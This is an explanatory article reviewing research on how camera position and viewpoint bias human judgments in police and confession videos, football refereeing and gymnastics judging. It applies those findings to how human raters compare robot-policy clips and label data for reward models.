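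The clips also differed in camera position, with the camera on the chest when the body was hidden and on the shoulder when it was visible. The researchers filmed each version separately, and although the actors rehearsed to match their movements, small differences may have remained. A better test would show the hand clearly in every clip and vary only how much of the picture the rest of the actor fills.

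The researchers also compared all 26 videos from their experiments. Viewers perceived more intent when the actor was on screen for a larger share of the video, and camera type had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for this. They estimated that an actor who is visible throughout is rated about 1.45 points higher on intent than one who is never visible. In the YouTube videos, screen time differs by 17 percentage points between the two kinds of footage, which would mean a gap of only about a quarter of a point.

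### Less perceived intent but more indictments

The last experiment took place in Chicago with 203 people who qualified for jury duty in Illinois. Everyone read a police report about an officer who knocked on the window of a car stopped in traffic. The startled driver accelerated and crashed. Some read only the report, while others also watched 70 seconds of body-camera or dashboard footage. All participants rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict (send the case to trial) on four charges.

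| | Report only | Report and body camera | Report and dashboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intent rating | 2.10 | 3.09 | 3.63 |
| Would indict for assault | 73% | 49% | 71% |
| Would indict for battery | 76% | 53% | 69% |
| Would indict for aggravated battery | 76% | 49% | 60% |
| Would indict for official misconduct | 79% | 65% | 79% |

The differences were statistically significant for every charge except official misconduct. Of the two groups that saw video, body-camera viewers saw less intent and were less willing to indict, which fits the earlier pattern. People who read only the report saw the least intent but were much more willing to indict than body-camera viewers.

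Turner and colleagues had not expected this result. They found that perceived intent only weakly predicted decisions to indict, and they suggest that readers may have imagined something different from what the video showed. The result also makes it hard to say which camera distorts judgment. Both videos led people to perceive more intent than the written report did, so the gap between the videos could mean that the body camera hides intent or that the dashboard camera exaggerates it.

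A preference label is an overall verdict, so it resembles the decision to indict more than the intent rating. Raters may not like a robot any better just because it looks more purposeful from one camera than from another. A study of viewpoint therefore needs to record people's choices as well as their impressions.

Group decisions enlarge the effect, as with the simulated juries in the slow-motion experiments. A US grand jury has 16 to 23 members and needs a majority to indict. If 16 people voted independently on the assault charge at the rates in the table, at least nine would vote to indict about 36% of the time after watching body-camera footage and 93% of the time after watching dashboard footage.

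### Cameras pointed at a suspect

Research on camera angles in police video grew out of earlier work on confessions. Police in the United States and many other countries usually place the camera behind the interrogator, facing the suspect. Judges and jurors then use the recording to decide whether the suspect confessed voluntarily.

In *Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter and Irvine, 1986), 24 students each watched a re-created interrogation from one of three viewpoints. They thought the confession was least coerced when the camera showed mainly the suspect, more coerced when it showed both people equally, and most coerced when it showed mainly the interrogator. The evidence was weak because only about eight students saw each viewpoint, but the same research group later found the bias in larger and more realistic experiments.

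*Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, by Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people watched a 30-minute confession. About 75% judged it voluntary when the camera faced the suspect, compared with 42% when it showed both people equally. The researchers told some viewers that they would have to justify their answers to a judge from the local criminal court. These viewers paid closer attention to the recording, but the camera angle still biased their judgments.

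*Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (2002), by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, reports the most realistic test. The researchers hired actors, two practising lawyers and a retired judge to re-enact the trial of Bradley Page, a college student convicted, largely because of his own confession, of killing his girlfriend. The re-enactment lasted about three hours, including a 30-minute confession filmed by two cameras at the same time. After watching it, 205 people gave individual verdicts. Of those who saw the confession from the camera facing the suspect, 31% voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who saw the suspect and interrogator equally.

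The camera viewpoint doubled the conviction rate in a trial with six witnesses, other evidence and arguments from both sides. Its effect did not differ significantly between students and older adults from three Ohio communities. Participants were confident in their verdicts, averaging 7.6 on a 9-point scale, and the viewpoint did not change their confidence.

### Warnings and professional experience

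Some of the mock jurors heard the judge warn them not to let the camera's perspective influence them. Others heard a general instruction about reliable and fair confessions, or no instruction at all. The instructions had no significant effect, but the groups were small. These were the shares voting guilty with no instruction and with the specific warning:

| Instruction | Camera on suspect | Equal focus |
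|---|---|---|
| None | 38% of 24 people | 11% of 18 people |
| Camera warning before the confession | 25% of 20 people | 20% of 20 people |
| Camera warning at the end of the trial | 23% of 22 people | 0% of 15 people |

The gap was 5 percentage points when the warning came first and 27 points without any instruction. The difference between these gaps could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to show that an early warning is useless.

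*Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (2002), by Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, gives more reason to doubt that warnings remove the bias. In four experiments, the bias persisted despite a forewarning, group deliberation, closer attention to the content of the confession, and the use of a longer confession based on a real case.

Experience in the legal system does not seem to prevent this bias either. The New York Times describes research in which judges and police interrogators showed it. The Times also reports that mock jurors who could not see the interrogator were less likely to call an interrogation coercive, even when the interrogator explicitly threatened the defendant. Those jurors could hear the threat, so missing information cannot be the only cause of the bias, though it might be with the falling cup.

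### Evidence that attention causes the bias

The usual explanation for camera perspective bias is illusory causation, the tendency to see whoever stands out in the picture as the cause of what happens. When the camera is on the suspect, the confession looks like the suspect's own choice, whereas filming the interrogator draws attention to the pressure on the suspect.

If the bias comes from what people look at, interfering with visual processing should weaken it. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three experiments that tested this. Before the confession, participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim. While they watched, some kept picturing the victim, which interferes with seeing, and others rehearsed a number, which occupies memory but not vision. Only picturing the victim disrupted the bias. Ware, Lassiter and colleagues (2008) tracked viewers' eyes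 and concluded that the time spent looking at each person explained part of the bias.

This is better evidence for an effect of attention than the body-camera experiments, because it changes how people process a recording without changing the recording itself. But someone busy picturing a victim may miss things besides the suspect's prominence, and the eye-tracking analysis explained only part of the effect.

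The same mechanism limits how much a balanced picture can reduce bias. In *The hidden consequences of racial salience in videotaped interrogations and confessions* (2010), Lassiter, Jager and colleagues examined recordings in which the suspect and the interrogator differed in race. White viewers tend to pay more attention to people from racial minorities, so a minority suspect can stand out even when both people take up equal space in the frame. By analogy, a brightly coloured robot arm might attract more attention than a grey one that fills the same area of the screen.

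### Showing both people equally

As a remedy, Lassiter's group recommends filming the suspect and the interrogator in profile, so that both are equally visible. New Zealand's police adopted this in the early 1990s, when they approved recording interviews nationally. One of the project's planners wrote to the researchers in 1993 that the police had chosen side profiles after reading the early work on camera angle. The policy drew on only one published experiment, the one with 24 students.

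The main argument for equal focus is that it leads to about the same judgments as a transcript or an audio recording. Jones (2018) cites a 2006 study with that result, and Lassiter and colleagues report the same result from their own experiments. In the 1986 experiment, however, people who read a transcript gave answers closest to those of people who saw mainly the interrogator. A transcript is also an imperfect standard, since it leaves out tone of voice, posture and silence.

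Lassiter and colleagues suggest that pointing the camera at the interrogator might work even better. In a second version of the Page trial, with 42 adults, the conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower with the camera on the interrogator than with equal focus. The adults deliberated in groups before giving individual verdicts, so this is weaker evidence than 42 independent verdicts would be.

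Many experts believe that Page's confession was false, which would make the lower conviction rate an improvement. In a similar experiment on the case of Peter Reilly, whom later evidence proved innocent, viewers were less likely to think him guilty when they saw mainly the interrogator. But viewers would also reach the right answer in these two cases if the camera angle made every confession look coerced. To show that the angle improves accuracy, researchers would need to include guilty suspects who confessed without undue pressure, which Lassiter and colleagues say has yet to be done.

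In *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (2025), Kassin, Cleary and colleagues recommend recording every interrogation in full, with equal focus on the suspect and the interrogator. They count 30 US states that require police to record interrogations for at least some crimes, but this count doesn't cover rules on camera placement.

### Failures to find the bias in confessions

Studies outside the United States have had mixed results. In Sweden, Landström, Af Hjelmsäter and Granhag (2007) used a real interview, filmed by three cameras at once, in which a masked man confessed. Their study, *The camera perspective bias*, had 96 observers, and later researchers count it among those that support the bias.

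In Japan, an experiment by Nakata and colleagues (2018) gave inconsistent results, possibly because it was too small. Tanda, Naka and Kawahara (2024), in *Replicating Camera Perspective Bias in the Japanese Justice System*, therefore ran two experiments with enough participants to detect the bias. One reused Nakata's mock interrogation, and the other repeated the original American study in the Japanese recording style. Neither found evidence of the bias.

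The Japanese format may be part of the reason. Nakata's experiment used a dual presentation, and viewers with a second picture depend less on one camera. Differences in the interrogations or the viewers could also matter. Tanda and colleagues conclude only that the bias may not be robust, at least in this format. Their result is a good reason not to assume the bias appears wherever a camera favours one person.

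### Body cameras that help, harm or make no difference

Results for police video vary even more. In *What do you see?*, Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022) showed 330 students a staged arrest in which the suspect pulls away, falls, hits his head and has a seizure. Students saw it from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three in turn. The camera had no significant overall effect on students' judgments of how threatening the officer seemed, how justified the officer's actions were or whether the force was reasonable. Warning students about camera bias made no difference either, though there was no overall bias for it to correct.

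Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield (2023), in *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters*, ran the largest of these tests, with 830 people. They filmed actors performing a polite two-minute traffic stop from the positions of the officer, the driver and a bystander. The average ratings of the officer's fairness, on a seven-point scale, were 5.82, 5.93 and 5.90 respectively. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread, puts ratings from the officer's view between 0.27 points lower and 0.05 points higher than those from the driver's view. If the officer's view produced any of the leniency that Turner and colleagues would predict, the effect was therefore probably very small.

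Pyo and colleagues suggest that the bias may appear only when an incident is contentious, but that doesn't explain why Turner and colleagues found one of their largest gaps for tipping over a cup. Sound may be more important. The traffic stop was mostly conversation, and viewers could hear what the officer said from every camera position, whereas Turner and colleagues removed the sound from all their videos. The studies also asked different questions, since intent isn't in doubt when an officer writes a ticket. Robot clips are more like the silent videos because they usually have no speech to make up for what the camera doesn't show.

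Some experiments found that body cameras made people judge officers more harshly. In *Content and Container*, Boivin, Bernier and colleagues (2022) describe their 2017 study, in which 231 students and 202 police cadets watched a staged shooting. Cadets who saw the body-camera version were more critical of the officer than cadets who saw surveillance footage, but the viewpoint did not affect students. According to Korva and colleagues, the body camera made the cadets think the suspect was further away, so they were more likely to say that the officer fired too early. Viewpoint can therefore change people's judgments by altering apparent distance, even if it doesn't change who is prominent.

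In their 2022 experiment, Boivin and colleagues showed 216 people three staged incidents, and the direction of the effect depended on the scene:

| Scene | Opinion | Body camera | Surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer strikes a man with a baton | Officer needs more training | 48% | 27% |
| Officers shoot a man with a knife | Officer needs more training | 59% | 72% |
| Officers shoot a man with a knife | Level of force was appropriate | 47% | 33% |

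The body camera made the baton strike look worse and the shooting look better. These were the clearest differences among many comparisons, most of which were not significant, so some may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the effect of viewpoint would not cancel out when comparing two clips filmed from the same viewpoint.

The same study tested added sound in a third scene, where a bystander's recording carried either neutral commentary or criticism of the police. Of the people who heard the criticism, 53% approved of the officers' actions, compared with 33% of those who heard the neutral commentary, although the researchers had predicted that criticism would lower approval.

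Other studies are similarly divided. According to reviews by Korva and colleagues and by Pyo and colleagues, people in Kalle and Hammock (2019) judged an officer more favourably when the camera focused on the citizen, but viewpoint made no difference in Parry and colleagues (2019). Poirier and colleagues (2022) found that body-camera footage led people to judge the officer more negatively. Nobody appears to have combined these studies in a meta-analysis, and the pooled estimate by Turner and colleagues covers only their own experiments.

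Body cameras do not consistently favour the officer, as they should if visual prominence were the main influence on such verdicts. Apparent distance, sound and what each camera hides probably influence them as well as prominence. Viewers' existing opinions matter too. In the experiments by Korva and colleagues and by Pyo and colleagues, people who trusted the police more also judged the officer more favourably, and this pattern was clearer than any effect of the camera.

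### Watching more than one view

Showing people footage from a second camera seems to reduce viewpoint bias more than warning them about it. Korva and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Jones and others in which people who watched body-camera footage rated an officer more favourably than people who watched surveillance footage, and telling people about the bias did not reduce it. People who watched both recordings gave about the same ratings as those who watched only the surveillance footage.

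Viewers therefore did not simply average the two views. The surveillance camera presumably showed something about the officer's conduct that the body camera missed, and viewers who saw it could take it into account. In the arrest video, by contrast, students with moderate trust in the police judged the officer more favourably after seeing all three views than after seeing only the body camera footage. That comparison was exploratory, and those students also saw the arrest three times, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

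These results strengthen the case for giving raters of robot clips a second viewpoint. A camera on a robot's wrist resembles a body camera, since it shows the object but little of the robot. A second camera across the room would show whether the arm brushed against a person or knocked something over on the way. A simple experiment could test whether this changes raters' choices by showing the same pairs of clips to three groups, one with the wrist view, one with the room view and one with both.

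## Where sports officials stand and what they get wrong

Experiments on police and courtroom video have produced conflicting results about how viewpoint changes verdicts, partly because nobody can check what an officer intended. Offside calls in football are easier to study because they depend on where the players were at one instant. Researchers can measure those positions and use geometry to predict the mistakes an official will make when standing in the wrong place.

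An attacker is in an offside position if, when a teammate plays the ball, the attacker's head, body or feet are closer to the opponents' goal than both the ball and the second-last opponent. The last opponent is usually the goalkeeper, so the second-last is usually a defender. The offside line runs across the pitch through that defender and is imaginary. An assistant referee runs along the touchline at the side of the pitch, tries to stay level with the offside line, and raises a flag for offside.

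### How a bad position tilts the offside line

On a plan of the pitch with the goal on the right, the assistant referee stands on the bottom touchline and the defender is 20 metres up from it. If the assistant is level with the defender, the assistant's line of sight through the defender runs along the offside line.

If the assistant moves 1 metre to the right, beyond the defender, the line of sight through the defender slants. Ten metres past the defender, it is half a metre to the left of the true offside line, so an attacker there who is 30 cm onside appears to the right of the defender and looks offside. Ten metres on the near side of the defender, it is half a metre to the right of the true line, so an attacker there who is 30 cm offside looks onside.

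The size of the error is:

error = assistant's distance from the offside line × gap between attacker and defender across the pitch / assistant's distance from the defender across the pitch

Here that is 1 × 10 / 20, or half a metre. Wühr, Fasold and Memmert (2015), in *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays*, describe how the mistakes reverse when the assistant is behind the line:

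| Assistant's position | Attacker farther away than the defender | Attacker nearer than the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the line (closer to the goal) | Onside can look offside | Offside can look onside |
| Behind the line | Offside can look onside | Onside can look offside |

Oudejans and colleagues proposed this explanation, the optical-error hypothesis, in *Nature* in 2000. According to The Irish Times, two elite youth teams played out 200 possible offsides, and professional assistant referees misjudged 40 of them. The researchers concluded that assistants were usually out of position, and that their mistakes depended on which side of the defender the attacker ran. Offside decisions from the 1998 World Cup supported this conclusion.

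### Attackers who seem ahead of where they are

The main rival explanation is the flash-lag effect. People asked where a moving object was at the moment of a flash tend to place it too far along its path. In football, the pass acts as the flash. An attacker running towards the goal would seem closer to it than he was, so assistants would wrongly flag onside players no matter where the assistants stood. The effect should be larger if the defender is running the other way, because the assistant would misplace both players. The flash-lag effect cannot explain why assistants miss real offsides.

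Gilis, Helsen and colleagues (2009), in *Interpretation and application of the offside law by expert assistant referees*, tested both explanations on a pitch with 70 international assistant referees who were candidates for the 2006 World Cup. Youth players staged 30 situations for each assistant. The assistants wrongly flagged 480 of 1,739 onside attackers (27.6%) and missed 61 of 353 offside ones (17.3%). They made more errors when the defender ran towards the attacker (30.4%) than when the defender stood still (21.3%).

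The researchers also measured where each assistant was standing. Their counts give these error rates:

| Assistant's position | Onside attackers wrongly flagged | Offside attackers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the line | 244 of 1,063 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Level with the line | 181 of 545 (33%) | 31 of 172 (18%) |
| Ahead of the line | 55 of 131 (42%) | 15 of 89 (17%) |

Gilis and colleagues take these results as evidence against the optical-error hypothesis, because wrong flags were more common than missed offsides in every position. The middle row supports their view most strongly, because assistants who were level with the line had almost no optical error but still flagged a third of onside attackers.

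But wrong flags also became more common as assistants moved from behind the line to ahead of it. The optical-error hypothesis predicts this if the attackers were mostly on the far side of the defender. It also predicts more missed offsides from behind the line, which did not happen. Both effects may have contributed. The assistants also chose their own positions, so the calls they faced from each position may have differed in difficulty.

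The same officials also judged computer animations, which they all watched on one screen, so their position on the touchline could not affect the results. Wrong flags were again more common than missed offsides, at 31.3% against 11.3%. The error rate was 23.8% when the animations ran at 6 frames per second and 28.9% when they ran at 8. Playback speed can therefore affect judgments of position as well as intent.

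### When the total hides the direction

In *Effect of positioning on the accuracy of decision making*, Mallo, Gonzalez Frutos and colleagues (2012) examined 165 close offside situations from the 2009 Confederations Cup, an international tournament. Assistant referees made 21 errors. Their error rate was 11% when they were ahead of the offside line and 10% when they were behind it, and the researchers concluded that position made no difference.

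Those totals combine opposite mistakes. Assistants ahead of the line wrongly flagged 5 of 18 onside attackers, compared with 4 of 65 for those behind it. Assistants behind the line missed 5 of 22 offside attackers, compared with 1 of 37 for those ahead. The optical-error hypothesis predicts this pattern when attackers are mostly on the far side of the defender. If position had no effect, each of these differences would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The numbers are small, though, and some assistants may have moved ahead of the line to follow an attacker they already thought was offside.

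An earlier study of the 2002 World Cup had found that the assistants' distance from the line did not differ between correct and incorrect calls. That comparison has the same weakness, because distance alone does not show which mistake an assistant is likely to make. Oudejans and two colleagues published a response in 2007. Helsen, Gilis and Weston replied in *Helsen, Gilis, and Weston (2006) do not err*, where they defended questioning whether optical error is "the only major account" of offside mistakes. Their position is compatible with optical error being one cause among several.

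Another cause is what officials do when they are unsure. Wühr and colleagues showed ordinary people still pictures of the moment of the pass. When the attacker and defender were nearly level, participants did little better than guessing and tended to answer "not offside". The researchers also cite a study of the English Premier League in which professional assistants missed offsides more often than they raised wrong flags. Football's governing bodies encourage assistants to favour the attacker when in doubt, so results may differ between studies partly because some officials follow that advice more closely than others. Instructions to raters about doubtful clips could shift labels in the same way.

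Standing farther away may help. *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer*, which covers a full year of matches in Germany's top division, reports fewer errors when assistants were farther from the play. The paper explains that the passer and the receiver then appear closer together, so it is easier to attend to both. Under the formula above, doubling the assistant's distance from the defender also halves the optical error if everything else stays the same.

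These problems persist on video. A researcher writing in The Conversation describes an experiment in which viewers placed the kick 132 milliseconds too late on average. An attacker running at 8 metres per second covers about a metre in that time. Viewers were more accurate when the camera was in line with the players or behind the goalkeeper than when it was at 45 degrees. From that angle, an attacker sometimes looked closer to the goal than he was. *A Step to VAR (2020)* argues that even video officials are likely to make errors of several centimetres because of limits on what people can resolve in television footage.

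### The angle of a gymnast's arms

In the cross on rings, a gymnast hangs with both arms stretched out sideways, and judges look for any deviation from horizontal. For *Judging the cross on rings*, Plessner and Schallies (2005) photographed gymnasts from several viewpoints at the same moment. They asked 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople to estimate the deviation in degrees. Half the participants also had to judge how long each picture stayed on screen.

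The judges were much more accurate overall. Experience may help them correct for viewpoint, an ability psychologists call shape constancy, or they may simply be better at estimating angles from any position.

Geometry shows how much there is to correct. For a distant camera level with the gymnast's shoulders, the angle in the picture follows from:

tan(angle in the picture) = tan(true angle) / cos(camera's angle from the front)

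Suppose the arms in a cross are 10 degrees from horizontal. They look 10 degrees off when viewed from directly in front, 14 degrees off from 45 degrees to the side, and 19 degrees off from 60 degrees to the side. Moving the camera sideways therefore exaggerates the fault, though perfectly horizontal arms still look horizontal from all three positions. From fully side-on, the arms point towards and away from the camera, so the viewer can't measure the deviation at all.

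If the camera angle is the same for two gymnasts, the one with the larger fault still looks worse, so the judge's preference may not change. But the angle would change the size of the difference, and it could reverse the ranking if the gymnasts faced different ways. For example, arms that are 10 degrees off look worse from 60 degrees to the side than arms that are 15 degrees off do from the front.

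*Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* cites a gymnastics study in which judges' scores were most reliable when they sat directly in front of the performance. Video review does not always provide a better view, because the cameras are typically fixed at the side, where parts of the gymnast's body can be out of sight, as *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam* notes.

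### Match studies of referees and fouls

Researchers have also looked for the best distance from which to judge a foul. The three studies below are the Confederations Cup study and two that Vater and colleagues summarise, one by De Oliveira and colleagues (2011) and one by Hossner and colleagues (2019).

| Matches | Incidents | Overall result | Result by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian under-20 matches | Over 300 fouls | 72% correct | Best at 20 to 25 m, with 81% correct |
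| 2009 Confederations Cup | 380 fouls | 14% wrong | Fewest errors at 11 to 15 m, with 7% wrong |
| 2014 World Cup | 1,527 possible fouls | 6.9% wrong | Wrongly called fouls 2.58 times as likely at 10 to 15 m |

The 2014 study found no effect of viewing angle. The studies conflict on distance, and the last two support almost opposite advice about the same few metres.

The two results may differ because the studies counted different things. Mallo and colleagues included only fouls that the referee had whistled for, so they could measure wrong whistles but not missed fouls. The 2014 study also included possible fouls where play continued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 possible fouls occur at each of two distances. A nearby referee whistles for 60 and is wrong about 6, while a distant referee whistles for 20 and is wrong about 4. The nearby referee is wrong on 10% of whistles and the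 distant one on 20%, but the nearby referee makes more wrong whistles per possible foul. Both results could be correct if referees whistle more readily when they are close.

A bigger problem is that referees stand in different places for different incidents. At the Confederations Cup, they were on average 15.0 metres from incidents in the central area of the pitch and 21.9 metres from those near the sides, where an assistant helps cover the play. They made errors in 13.2% of the central incidents and 17.2% of those near the sides. Distance might explain the higher error rate near the sides, but so might the type of challenge, confusion about which official should decide, or players blocking the view.

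Fatigue and the speed of play could have a similar influence. A fast counterattack can leave the referee far behind and out of breath, with a difficult collision to judge. The error rate in the central area rose to 23% in the last 15 minutes of matches. Referees' average distance was almost the same for correct calls (16.7 metres) as for incorrect ones (17.0 metres). Being 11 to 15 metres away was an advantage only in the central area, where the 38 errors were spread over six distance bands, and the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049).

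Studying more matches would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't remove this confounding. Researchers could adjust for the speed of play or the area of the pitch, but they would still have to measure everything that affects both where referees stand and how hard the decision is. Showing the same incident from several positions avoids the problem.

### The same incidents from nine positions

Vater and colleagues did this with the same 18 situations they used to compare slow motion with normal speed. They chose real incidents from the 2014 World Cup and the Champions League. Two actors with football experience re-enacted each one while five cameras tracked their movements, and the researchers used the recordings to animate the players.

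They then placed a virtual camera 5, 15 or 25 metres away. At each distance, it was either aimed between the two players, which referees learn to treat as the ideal view, or placed 45 degrees to either side. This produced 162 scenes, which ten amateur referees watched on a screen 3 metres wide. The researchers randomly varied the kits, stadium and weather to make repeated incidents harder to recognise. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the original referee's decision of foul, dive or neither.

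Neither distance (p = 0.23) nor angle (p = 0.76) had a significant overall effect on accuracy, but the effect of distance depended on the type of incident. From 5 metres, referees were about equally accurate on fouls and fair challenges, but from 15 and 25 metres they were more accurate on fouls. Vater and colleagues suggest that a close view may help referees see that there was no contact.

Distance had a clearer effect on certainty, which referees rated from 1 to 6 after each scene. They were less certain at 25 metres than at 5 or 15. They were also somewhat more certain when they were right, averaging 4.25 for correct decisions and 3.85 for incorrect ones. In a labelling project, a distant camera might therefore produce more ties and "can't tell" answers even if the remaining labels were just as accurate.

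The experiment fixes the main weakness of the match studies, but it is too small to show that viewpoint has no effect. In a simple comparison of two viewpoints with ten people, researchers would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about 70% of the time. Each referee also saw every incident nine times, so anyone who recognised an incident despite the new kits could have repeated an earlier answer, which would hide an effect of viewpoint.

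The test also left out some of the worst views. The camera always pointed at the incident and was never placed directly behind a player whose body would hide the contact. Each scene contained only four to seven players, so fewer bodies could block the view than in a real match. The accuracy scores covered whether a foul had occurred but not which card it deserved. The paper reports the cards only as totals across all nine positions, so viewpoint might have changed how serious a foul looked without affecting the main result.

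### Why the question matters as much as the angle

Camera position predictably affects judgments that depend on how things line up in the picture. Judging offside requires comparing the positions of two players at different depths, and judging a cross on the rings requires measuring an angle. Moving the camera changes how both appear even when nothing is hidden, so the viewer has to correct for it.

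Referees have more clues when judging fouls, such as a leg swinging, the ball changing direction or a player stumbling, and many of these remain visible from 45 degrees to either side. This may be why angle made little difference to foul decisions in the 2014 matches and in the animations, and why Mather and Breivik's officials showed no significant difference between wide and tight shots. Judgments of intent may still depend on who is visually prominent, as in some of the police and confession experiments.

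Contact is harder to judge when nothing visibly reacts to it, as with OpenAI's robot hand, because raters have to rely on apparent depth.

A camera that is out of line with the target can bias a comparison even when it films both clips. Suppose two robots must each push a block up to a line on a table, and both stop 2 cm short. The camera is 20 cm beyond the line and 2 metres from a mark that raters use to judge where the line is. Robot A's block is 30 cm farther from the camera than the mark, and robot B's is 30 cm nearer. The offside formula gives an error of 20 × 30 / 200, or 3 cm, for each block, but in opposite directions. A's block appears 1 cm past the line and B's appears 5 cm short, so raters would prefer A even though the robots did equally well.

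Placing the camera level with the line would remove this error, and moving it farther back while zooming in would reduce it. But a camera can be level with only one line at a time. Football assistant referees have the same problem at penalty kicks, when they may need to watch both the goal line and the offside line. IFAB's *Positioning, movement and teamwork* recommends that the assistant stand level with the penalty mark to judge offside when technology can check the goal line. A robot task that requires alignment in two directions needs a second camera, or a sensor that measures one position directly.

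## How robot and video systems are now shown to human raters

Many people who rate robots today see far more than the 2017 raters, who watched clips of one to two seconds. Some stand next to the robot while it works, and others watch recordings of whole attempts. But someone still has to choose the cameras, when each attempt stops, and which answers raters can give.

### Raters in the room with the robot

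Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, compared seven robot-arm policies at seven universities. Each comparison followed these steps:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and does not tell the evaluator which ones they are.
2. The evaluator arranges objects in front of the robot and writes an instruction.
3. The first policy runs until it completes the task or reaches a time limit.
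4. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second policy.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one was better and explains why in writing.

The evaluator watches live, so playback speed can't affect the judgment. The evaluator can also lean over to look behind an object, see depth with both eyes, hear a collision and check afterwards whether a lid is shut. A person who rates the recording has only the views from the robot's wrist camera and its external cameras. But the evaluator in the room sees the attempts one after the other and has to compare the second with a memory of the first.

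In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator either preferred one policy even though the progress scores were equal or preferred the policy with the lower score. Speed was sometimes the reason. In one comparison, both policies succeeded, and the evaluator chose the one that moved rapidly over the one that seemed sluggish. A rater who watched both attempts at four times normal speed might not have found either sluggish.

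To check their rankings, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators score all seven policies on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. Rankings from the 612 paired comparisons matched these results better than a conventional test on a fixed set of tasks. The match shows that the paired comparisons covered a good sample of tasks, but not that evaluators judged each attempt correctly, because the same evaluators made both sets of judgments.

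*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Full-time operators ran both policies on the same robot, with the same objects, starting setup and time limit, and could call a tie. The main ranking is based on whether each policy succeeded rather than which one the operator preferred, so it relies less on impressions of style.

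The operators did not know which systems they were judging, but they could probably guess in some cases. Three of the eight systems were general AI models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which had to contact a remote server before every movement. These models acted much less often than the specialised robot policies, and a robot that keeps stopping to wait is easy to recognise. Cutting the pauses from a recording would hide this difference and make the slower systems look better than they do in person.

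### Small details that decide success

Nguyen and colleagues also trained five policies on specific tasks and tested each policy 25 times per task. Some of the success criteria depend on details that a badly placed camera would miss. In one task, the robot has to close a laptop, and the attempt fails if a visible gap remains between the lid and the base. A policy called π0.5 closed the lid fully in 17 attempts and got it at least nearly closed in all 25. Another policy, MolmoAct2, closed it fully in only 7 attempts but got it at least nearly closed in 24.

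If raters had watched from a camera above the laptop, where the gap wasn't visible, they would have put the success rates at 100% and 96% instead of 68% and 28%, a difference of 4 percentage points instead of 40.

In another task, the robot puts a cube into a drawer and closes it. The final picture can't show whether the cube is inside, but an operator can open the drawer and look.

A single camera view often leaves out something a rater needs to see. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which annotators examined 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed by up to three cameras, and recorded whether each view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. The share of wrong labels could be much lower, because a rater with a partial view may still guess correctly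 or decline to answer.

### Crowdworkers who compare recordings

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk instead of in-person evaluators. Software rebuilt scenes from existing robot videos in a simulator and ran six policies in them. Workers then watched two short clips, side by side, of different policies attempting the same task from the same starting state. They first described what each robot had done, then chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers found that requiring a written answer made the labels more accurate.

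The first ten pairs were a quiz, and only workers who got at least eight right could continue. The quiz removes careless workers but would not reveal a viewpoint bias, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs whose differences were easy to see in the video.

The study collected 8,749 comparisons and left ties out of the ranking. This matters if a camera hides the difference between two policies. Suppose raters call 90 of 100 comparisons ties and split the other ten 7 to 3. The win rate in the ranking would be 70%, even though raters usually saw no difference.

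### Labels for training reward models

For *PAWS* (2026), ten people compared clips of a simulated robot pressing a button or opening a door, giving 500 labels per task. Each clip had its own play, pause and stop buttons, so a rater could study one clip for longer than the other. *Residual Reward Models* printed each clip's score above the animation. It offered volunteers an "equal" answer but asked them to avoid it, so those who saw no difference had more reason to follow the printed score.

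A few labels can affect a lot of training. In *CLIFT* (2026), an evaluator compared whole attempts by a humanoid robot and produced 100 labels. The evaluator was told to prefer the attempt that did the task better, with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts. An AI model proposed several sets of rewards for each attempt, and the human labels determined which set to keep. The researchers then trained a single reward model on the selected rewards from every task. If the video made jerky motion look smooth, the resulting errors in the labels could affect tasks that nobody had labelled.

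Other researchers show raters only successful attempts. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared such attempts on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 meant no preference. The reported win rate was 69.7% across all comparisons and 80.4% excluding ties, which implies that about 13% were ties. When both robots succeed, raters have to judge by qualities such as stability and safety, so the way the clips are shown can influence them more.

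*Grana* (2026) compared two ways of asking twelve annotators to label 100 recorded attempts. They either gave progress scores directly or marked where each subtask ended and how good the actions were. Reviewers accepted 76% of the direct scores and 90% of the combined markings. The second method was also faster, taking 1.5 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. Reviewers could still accept inaccurate labels, because they could miss the same details as the annotators when watching the same video.

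### Comparisons of generated videos

Researchers use similar comparisons to rate AI-generated videos. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on videos made from the same text prompts. The voting buttons stayed locked for ten seconds, long enough for each clip to play through at least once. Annotators then had to pick the better video and say whether it was much, clearly or slightly better, with no option for a tie.

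*VibeVideoBench* (2026) showed raters two videos in synchronised players and let them answer "tie" or "both bad". This makes it easier to compare the same moment in both videos, but a rater watching the left one can miss a brief mistake in the right one. *WorldPhy* (2026) had annotators rate about 2,000 generated videos of robots, and notes that physical errors can be brief and occupy only a small part of the frame.

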